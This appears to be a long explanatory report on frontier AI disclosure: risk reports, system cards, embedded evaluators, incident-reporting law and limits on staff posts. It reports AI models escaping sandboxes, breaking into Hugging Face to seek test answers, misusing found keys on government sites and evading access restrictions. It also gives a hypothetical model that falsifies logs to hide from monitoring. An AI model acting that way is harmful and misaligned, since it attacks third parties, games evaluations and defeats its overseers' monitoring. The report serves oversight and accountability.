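In a risk report, unlike in a system card, the company has to argue that all its models and safeguards together keep the danger low. Anthropic's February 2026 report therefore includes material that a reader would not expect in a system card, such as descriptions of how the company monitors Claude Code and protects its model weights, and a list of all Claude models by release date.

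The August report is 186 pages long and covers February to July. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) counts four threat models, or ways things could go badly wrong, and notes that Anthropic raised two of its ratings, though none went above "low". Anthropic raised misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic's best tests for it no longer measured improvement because the models were already scoring near the top.

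Mowshowitz was sceptical about these reports at first but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he credits Anthropic with revealing a lot that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. That is fair, as most of the known weaknesses of the August report came to light because Anthropic disclosed them or let METR look.

The sentence about research speed is the clearest example. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 for one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more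 informative than "less than two".

The small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold at exactly 2. As Cotra explains it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and when AI could plausibly be the cause. Readers who knew this would naturally take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that the company was below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence may have been literally true, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain it was.

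METR did not publish the correction until 83 days after the report and 113 days after the end of the period the report covered. By then Anthropic had written in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

In May, METR (2026) concluded that February's report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

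Anthropic also retroactively changed its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering that a safeguard against such misuse had had a gap for eleven months, rud.is reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes other weaknesses in the August report, including a rewritten threshold for novel weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Anyone comparing "below the threshold" in two reports therefore has to check that both use the same threshold.

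### What system cards leave out

Some researchers have tried to measure how much a system card tells its readers using the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports (STREAM), a checklist of what outsiders need to know to judge a test. Its first version covers tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. The questions include whether the company names the exact model version, gives an example question, describes how it elicited the model's capabilities, states how many times it ran the test, compares the result with human performance, and says what evidence would disprove its conclusion.

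Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored three reports from spring 2025 against it. Two of the three analysts independently judged most tests, and all three then settled disagreements. They sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 |
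| OpenAI's o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic's Claude 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because not every question applies to every test. Of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three reports met 8 fully and another 8 partly, so companies could improve a good deal by copying each other. No report met the other seven even partly. These include full details of elicitation, example questions and conditions that would falsify a conclusion.

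Readers can miss a model's progress if the system card doesn't explain how the test format might affect the scores. In OpenAI's o3 report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model has to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format but not how it might affect the result, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later. A reader comparing an employee's post about o3's progress in biology with the system card could easily have concluded that the post was exaggerated.

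Google, by contrast, compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how much the improvement mattered. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is uneven because the experts took a harder version of the test than the model did.

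STREAM scores how complete a report is, so a company could score well by fully describing a badly designed test. McCaslin also helped write the standard, and the companies had not seen it when they published these reports. The three companies were among the most open developers on this subject. Others had published no report for their best models or had disclosed too little for a useful comparison.

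A wider measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities. It scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about training data, computing, risks and the use of their models. In the December 2025 edition, the average fell from 58 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The fall in the average may partly reflect changes to the index, because the researchers had changed some of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. A high score like IBM's is little evidence that any particular test result is right.

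The card may also not exist yet. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report that Reed and colleagues scored is dated June 27, 2025, twelve weeks after Google had called its documentation "forthcoming". Supporting documents can be late even when the card is on time. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, it had prepared a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model but planned to publish it shortly after the release. For a few days or weeks after a launch, a staff post may be the only public description of a result.

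### Assessors inside the companies

If the public can't see the evidence, an AI company can show it to an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with staff-like access inside the company and agreed rights to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had started to give such access to a team from METR. The six-person team has company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it is doing this because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, as some of it would help malicious actors or competitors.

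OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, which names four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope, and two have described theirs publicly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating).

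| Company | Assessor | What the company can do to the assessor's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Require narrow redactions, but not veto a report |
| Anthropic | SecureBio and Accenture | Apply tighter limits on publishing, along with less access |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | Redact confidential information and request delays |

The word "narrow" is important because Anthropic could redact anything that was not public from the November assessment, and it redacted heavily. If METR's next reports still omit most of the key evidence, the new terms will not have changed much for readers.

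OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, pledged on September 12 that the company would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's pilot and praises the choice of groups, but concludes that the pilot does not meet that pledge. Safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

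In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI was limiting the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the limits could leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users.

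Meinke's post can be compared with Apollo Research's announcement from three weeks earlier, in which Apollo said it would assess models "throughout training, evaluations, and internal deployment". That is far more than one part of one model's training. The same sentence mentions "scoped rules of access", but outsiders can't see those rules, so they can't tell whether OpenAI narrowed the scope or Apollo had expected too much. Either way, until the post appeared, anyone relying on the November announcements would have overestimated what Apollo was able to examine. Apollo had negotiated for the right to explain the limits of its work in public, which it regards as essential to the pilot. Readers of any embedded evaluator's report should check for that right, because without it the evaluator might report no problem without disclosing that it was not allowed to look.

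### What the law requires companies to publish

Many of these documents were voluntary at first, but some are now compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. Before or when they release a new or substantially changed frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report. A company that releases a frontier model in California without a card or equivalent document is now breaking the law as well as a promise, and the state's attorney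 general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The law leaves two large gaps for someone checking a post. It requires only summaries, so a company can comply without giving the attempt count, the prompts or most of the other details on the STREAM checklist. It also doesn't require publication until a model is released to outsiders, so it doesn't cover a model like Anthropic's Model 2. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, normally every three months, but those summaries are exempt from public records requests. Duties to report incidents are separate.

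Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The act also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, whether in formal documents or elsewhere, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

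The European Union relies more on confidential disclosure. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation since August 2025 and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of their training content, but this rarely helps readers check a claim about what a model can do. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

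Regulators get more detail through the EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Under the safety chapter, developers of the most capable models send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. They have to publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive information from it. The AI Office may therefore be able to check an employee's claim against the full, unpublished report.

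## Deciding whether a finding must be reported as an incident

A developer mostly controls when its model reports are due, because it must publish one when it releases a model. But deadlines for incident reports start when the company discovers an incident, and the shortest is one day. An employee who notices something strange in a log should therefore tell the company's incident team before deciding whether to post about it.

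### Findings, hazards and incidents

A capability finding describes a model, whereas hazards and incidents are events. A hazard could plausibly lead to harm, and an incident has led to harm. The OECD uses roughly these definitions for its public monitor. For example, testers have a finding if they learn that a model can break into servers. They have a hazard if they then notice that the test computer has an unguarded internet connection, and an incident if the model uses that connection to break into another company.

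Laws define incidents more narrowly, as a case from July 2026 shows. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models were in a sandbox whose only way out was an internal service that fetched software packages. They exploited an unknown flaw in that service, moved between machines until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the test answers.

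Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible, according to a commentary in Lawfare. This was an incident in the ordinary sense of the word, since the models had attacked another company's systems, but KQED reported that California's law did not require OpenAI to report it.

### What California counts

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, requires developers to report every "critical safety incident". The definition, in LegiScan's *CA SB53*, covers four kinds of event:

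- Someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

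A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. CounselStack, which reproduces the section, lists some exceptions, such as harm from information people could easily have found elsewhere.

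Only the fourth kind of event can be reportable when nobody is harmed. This was deliberate. According to a California State Assembly analysis, changes to the bill narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". The Hugging Face breach apparently injured no one, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion.

KQED also wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but this is less clear. The exclusion belongs to the fourth category and covers evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking and intended the models to stay in the sandbox, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply. Even then, OpenAI would have had nothing to report unless the models had used deception, and exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deceptive. Staff should not assume that an event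 is exempt just because it happened during a test.

The day before it took responsibility for the breach, OpenAI disclosed another case, this one from internal use. A model that could work alone for very long periods had behaved in ways that the company's evaluations had failed to catch. According to KQED, the model had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations based on the behavior it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access. The exclusion for evaluations would not cover such a case, but without an injury the event is reportable only if it meets the rest of the fourth definition.

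If an event qualifies, the developer has 15 days from discovering it to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the reporting section on CounselStack, the report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later, so it can meet the deadline even if its investigation is unfinished.

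These deadlines apply to every frontier developer, but only the large ones risk the act's civil penalties, according to the law firm O’Melveny.

The public cannot obtain the reports through California's public records law. State officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government after weighing risks to trade secrets and security. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary, but Johnson (2025) notes that it will be anonymised, so readers won't learn which models were involved. As of August 2026, the state's register of required reports (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*) listed no summary, as expected before the first due date. In December 2026, outsiders therefore cannot tell how many reports, if any, developers have filed.

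### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought its definitions close to California's, but its reporting deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. According to Hochul's announcement, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Reports go to the state, which is setting up an AI oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

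The EU's duty has applied since August 2025. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

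- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The voluntary code of practice turns "undue delay" into days, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Days to the first report |
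|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying out of model weights | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 |

The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require reporting. The European Commission can fine developers that break the AI Act up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, though the code itself sets no fines. The AI Office must protect confidential information and does not have to publish the reports.

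The Hugging Face breach fits the code much better than California's law, because the code lists cyberattacks and does not require that anyone be hurt. But the AI Act generally does not cover research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, and one of the models involved was unreleased. OpenAI had also named GPT-5.6 Sol, so that exception alone probably would not have decided whether a report was required. Whether the AI Office received a report is not public. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

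| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, since January 2026 | No, starts January 1, 2027 | Yes, since August 2025 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | The state | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

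### From the first alert to the report

All three laws make the company responsible for reporting, so the person who notices the problem does not normally file the report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company may learn of a possible incident through automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or the press. Staff follow an internal response plan to decide whether it is a safety incident and how severe it is, and response teams look for the cause and contain the damage. The company then checks whether any law requires a report and gathers the facts for the authorities. It has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, some of which must also be reported.

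The employee should save the transcript and logs, record when they first saw the problem, and alert the incident team the same day. The California act does not define "discovering", so a regulator might argue that the company discovered an incident when its engineer did. An engineer who spends a week privately checking whether the behaviour is real may have used up half of the 15-day reporting period.

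A made-up case shows how the deadlines work. A large developer sells a model in California, New York and the EU, and its engineers also use it to maintain servers. On Monday, December 7, 2026, during routine maintenance, the model copies a password and writes false log entries to hide this from the monitoring system. It then uses the password to break into the computers of a company that delivers medicines. An engineer notices the false entries on Wednesday, December 9, and the incident team traces the intrusion the same day. On Friday, December 11, the team learns that a diabetic patient needed hospital treatment because the intrusion had delayed an insulin delivery.

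On December 9, the team knows that the model deceived the company during real work, so California's exclusion for evaluations doesn't apply. Because the team does not yet know of any injury, the event is reportable only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgement. If it does, the report is due by December 24. On December 11, the team learns that loss of control of the model has caused bodily injury, which makes the decision much easier. The deadline would be December 26 if counted from that day, but December 24 is safer. If other patients are about to run out of insulin and their lives are in danger, the company has 24 hours to warn a suitable authority.

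The company knew on December 9 that its model had carried out a cyberattack, so its first report under the EU code is due on December 14, ten days before its California report. If the company files that day and the incident remains unresolved, it must file an update by January 11. If the patient's injury is serious, a separate 15-day limit applies, ending on December 26. If the patient had died on December 11, that limit would have been ten days, ending on December 21.

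New York requires no report because its law is not in force yet. If the same events took place a month later and the company determined on January 11, 2027, that they were a critical safety incident, it would have to report by January 14.

Now suppose the medicine company was fictional and testers had built the scenario to see whether the model would deceive them. Because nobody was hurt and the deception happened in a test designed to elicit it, none of the three regimes requires an incident report. The result is a finding and belongs in the system card.

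### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI had tightened its internal rules a month before its next escape. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the procedures in August. Monitoring tools were to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, they had to pause the training run or evaluation immediately.

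On September 16 OpenAI also began publishing reports of model misbehaviour under a voluntary scheme, set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The first six reports covered behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) noted that OpenAI was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

Four days later, an internal research model was training on a task that involved searching for information, with access supposedly limited to a stored copy of the web. The model found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates web addresses into computers' numerical addresses, and used the gap to ask a public chatbot about its research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the times, and the table adds other reports' accounts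 of who knew.

| When | Who learned of it | How |
|---|---|---|
| September 20, within 15 minutes | OpenAI's monitoring staff | An automated alert, which someone acknowledged three minutes later |
| About five days later | The public | A report on OpenAI's alignment website |
| Unknown | Authorities | No notification appears to be public |

The alert came well within the limit OpenAI set in August, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. Under the August procedures, staff should have stopped it after half an hour unless they had confirmed the alarm was false, so it probably ran about two hours too long.

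OpenAI stopped only the affected run at first. According to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it "subsequently decided" to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any work in which they used tools. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reported that training resumed on October 1, after 11 days. Those 11 days count from the escape, so the wider pause may have been shorter.

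On Friday, September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites over the summer, and hours later it announced the training pause, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company was still reviewing those incidents, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). Agents had used developer keys they had found online to get Census Bureau data, and had reposted public information from the SEC. Transluce, one of the groups that later became embedded assessors at OpenAI, separately reported that agents apparently linked to the company had tried to break into an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the department found no sign that its site was affected.

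California law probably did not require OpenAI to report the September 20 escape. Nobody was hurt, and using a gap in a filter to ask a chatbot for help does little to show a greater risk of catastrophe. The exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception would not have applied, because the escape happened in training. If OpenAI's lawyers had thought the escape was reportable, the company would have had until October 5 to file a confidential report.

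In another case, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian portal for Medicare statistics in June, but Australian authorities heard of it only in September, TechSpot reported. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not prevent such a delay if the company takes months to notice what its agent did.

During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In it, OpenAI admitted that its earlier safety argument had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November frontier training had no live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

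### Posts and confidential reports

A post on X does not satisfy any of these reporting duties, even if it contains every fact the authority would want. In California, the developer must report to the Office of Emergency Services. The act allows only one kind of substitute, which excludes blog posts and system cards. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict, and a company may follow that instead after declaring that it intends to do so.

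A post may, however, start the reporting period. OpenAI lists the press among the ways it may learn of an incident, and the EU code suggests that developers check social media posts, research papers and incident databases for signs of incidents. If an outsider posts convincing evidence that a company's model attacked them, the company will struggle to argue that it discovered the incident weeks later. An employee who writes "we first saw this in August" also gives regulators a date from which to count the reporting period.

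Members of the public can send reports through the same portal as developers. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to it. The state must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public, so a public report does not replace the company's own.

A public disclosure can alert other companies to problems they may share. *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that after OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity evaluations and gained unauthorised access. A confidential report to a state office would not have prompted that review unless officials had passed it on to a competitor, which the act doesn't provide for. OpenAI also disclosed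 the flaw its models had exploited in the package software, which other companies that run the software need to know about.

Confidential reports are better for details that would help an attacker, such as a security gap the company has not yet closed. They are also harder to use for publicity. A company that has a legal duty to report and something useful to tell the public can file first and post afterwards, leaving out any details that are still dangerous.

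KQED noted that no law in force requires companies to tell the public about such escapes, although California requires them to disclose data breaches. The public therefore learns about incidents mostly from voluntary disclosures, journalists and outside researchers.

### Databases built from press coverage

Two public databases collect reports of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group all reports of the same event under one incident number. The OECD's monitor relies on press coverage and AI-written summaries, as its ROME entry showed.

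The AI Incident Database's entry on Claude Mythos Preview, the model that emailed a researcher in the park, shows how much an incident record depends on its sources. The entry draws on Anthropic's system card and two news articles. One article describes the model as having accessed the internet "without authorisation", although the database's editors state in their summary that testers had told it to get out. The entry dates the incident to April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic published the card, but the test must have taken place earlier. A chart of incidents by month would therefore partly show when companies publish.

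Incidents are also hard to count. The same page links to an entry about OpenAI agents that reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites in 53 instances. The database lists those 53 instances as one incident, just as it does the single Mythos episode. Grouping helps someone looking up a case, but a total of such entries has no clear unit.

OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks*, an entry in its monitor, classifies Jacob Coxon's resignation as a hazard because his fears and calls for caution "indicate a plausible risk of future harm". No AI system did anything in this event, and by the same reasoning any widely reported warning counts as a hazard. Any danger Coxon was right about existed before he resigned, and his thread did not create a new one. The AI-generated explanation also refers to what "the article" is centred on, which suggests the software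 classified the news coverage rather than an event. The OECD cautions that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views, but a researcher who downloads the data and counts hazards would include this one.

The most serious distortion is that companies that disclose more look worse. Suppose one lab has 10 incidents in a year and discloses 8, while another has 40 and discloses 4. A database built from disclosures would show twice as many for the first lab, although the second had four times as many. KQED named OpenAI and Anthropic as the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures, though the Alibaba-affiliated paper about the ROME agent arguably described one too. KQED added that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers does not mean they had no such failures.

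Both databases help readers find cases and their original documents, but they cannot show which company's models misbehave most or whether incidents are becoming more common. California's yearly summary will at least be based on reports that developers had to file, but it won't name the developers. If KQED is right about the law, the summary also won't have to include the Hugging Face breach.

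## What employers and securities law allow staff to post

The laws on incidents let a lab tell the public what happened once it has filed any required report, but its engineers may still have to keep quiet. Employees who want to post findings are bound by the confidentiality agreements they signed when they joined, and securities law adds further limits if the company has sold shares to the public or is about to. US rules matter most here because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are American companies.

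### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

People who join a technology company normally promise in writing not to disclose its confidential information. These agreements usually define confidential information broadly enough to cover unreleased models, test results and internal discussions. An employee who breaks the promise can be fired or sued, even if no competitor could use what they disclosed.

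Trade secret law covers less but carries heavier penalties. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, provided its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A court can make someone who wrongfully discloses a trade secret pay for the owner's losses, plus up to twice that amount if they acted wilfully and maliciously.

Suppose an engineer posts that an unreleased model has refuted a famous conjecture. Competitors learn that this is possible, which may encourage them to try, but not how to do it. If the engineer adds that the ability appeared after a particular change in training, the post reveals part of the method, and deleting it won't make the method secret again. Either post probably breaks a confidentiality agreement if nobody approved it, and the second could also disclose a trade secret.

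Under US labour law, employers can't stop most employees from discussing pay and working conditions with each other or in public. Other laws protect some people who report dangers. None of these laws gives staff a general right to publish test results.

In its published code of conduct, Google tells staff not to disclose confidential information in outside communications, including social media posts, and not to imply without permission that they speak for the company. It refers them to internal policies for details. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not appear to have published their social media rules for staff, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a post broke them. Nasdaq requires listed companies to publish a code of conduct covering all employees, so at least the outline of Anthropic's rules should be public now that it has listed its shares.

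Research papers often go through a separate review. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. DeepMind replied that the changes preserved its teams' ability to publish. Such an embargo restricts social media posts even if it doesn't mention them, because posting a paper's main result on X would defeat its purpose.

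### Two departures in 2025

In February 2025 Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at xAI, posted his personal ranking of AI models for writing code. He put Grok 3, which xAI had not yet released, below several OpenAI models and marked its place as provisional. De Kraker said xAI told him to delete the post or be fired, on the grounds that acknowledging Grok 3's existence disclosed confidential information. He resigned instead. xAI does not appear to have published its own version of events.

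The objection looks weak as De Kraker described it, because Elon Musk had already announced in January that Grok 3 was coming soon. xAI could have argued more convincingly that readers assume an insider has seen internal tests, even if he labels his views as opinion, so a low ranking could put customers off before the launch. But the same rule also shields a company from unfavorable comparisons while it prepares its own. Within days of De Kraker's departure, xAI published the majority-vote scores that put Grok 3 ahead of OpenAI's model.

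Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. Wired reported in December, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. In a parting message, Cunningham told colleagues that his team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's de facto advocacy arm.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in a memo responding to the complaint that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it puts AI into the world and has to take responsibility for the outcomes. A spokesperson told Wired that the company had hired its first chief economist and widened its economic research. OpenAI had not stopped publishing, as Cunningham was an author of a large study of how people use ChatGPT that came out the month he left. However, that study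 was not about harm, so it is weak evidence against the complaint.

De Kraker's post was public before xAI objected, so readers could judge it, but if OpenAI turned down a paper about job losses, outsiders would normally not hear of it.

### When a post counts as an offer of shares

Securities law restricts publicity so that investors don't get excited about a company before they can read a full account of its business. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company may not offer shares to the public before it has filed a registration statement. Lawyers call breaking this rule "gun-jumping". The act defines an offer broadly, and the SEC has long treated publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer, even if it never mentions them.

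Congress originally banned all offers, written or spoken, until a registration took effect, as SEC chair Paul Atkins recalled in a May 2026 speech, *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing Public Markets*. Congress and the SEC have since relaxed the ban, so what a company may say depends on the stage of the offering.

| Stage | Anthropic's dates in 2026 | What the company may tell the public about its shares |
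|---|---|---|
| Before the public filing | Until October 26 | Little beyond a bare notice that it plans an offering |
| After the filing, before it takes effect | October 26 to about November 19 | Spoken offers are allowed, but written ones generally need an official prospectus |
| After it takes effect | From about November 19 | The company may sell shares, and dealers must supply the prospectus for 25 more days |

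The first stage continued after Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft on June 1, because such a draft does not count as a filing. A post on X counts as written communication, so it also falls under the stricter rule in the second stage.

"Quiet period" is an informal name for this time. According to an SEC page for investors, federal securities law does not define the term, which has historically meant the second stage. Companies often apply it from when they start preparing an offering.

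During a quiet period, one SEC rule lets a company that is going public keep releasing factual information of a kind it has regularly released before, provided the information is meant for customers and others rather than investors. A mathematician who has announced several results found with a model can probably announce another. An executive who adds that the result will make the company dominate a huge market is talking to investors, and the rule does not protect that statement. The rule also gives little protection to a company that started announcing research results only when it needed to sell shares.

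If the SEC thinks a company has promoted its shares too early ("gun-jumping"), it can delay the offering. Buyers may also have up to a year to return their shares for a refund. That is a large risk to take for one employee's post, so a cautious lawyer will tell staff to say less than the law allows.

The notice that Anthropic (2026) posted on its website on October 26 is an example of that caution. It gives the type of shares, the exchange and the trading symbol, and says that the number of shares and the price are still undecided. The rest is legal wording, including a statement that the announcement is not an offer to sell, and the notice doesn't mention what Claude can do.

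### SpaceX's loud quiet period

SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, went public in June. Six months earlier, an internal email had told staff not to discuss or promote the planned offering, including the company's growth and valuation, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Said to Notify Employees of Quiet Period Ahead of IPO* (2025). The restriction covered social media, interviews, conferences and other appearances. As reported, it was about the offering rather than the company's technology, so an engineer who described a rocket test might not have broken it.

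Musk was less careful. The Information reported that in February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he had to "be careful about saying things about companies that might go public", then talked about how SpaceX would put data centres in space. On June 4, SpaceX streamed on X an interview with him from a JPMorgan Chase event for hundreds of wealthy clients. One person who had worked on dozens of offerings told The Information they had never seen anything like it.

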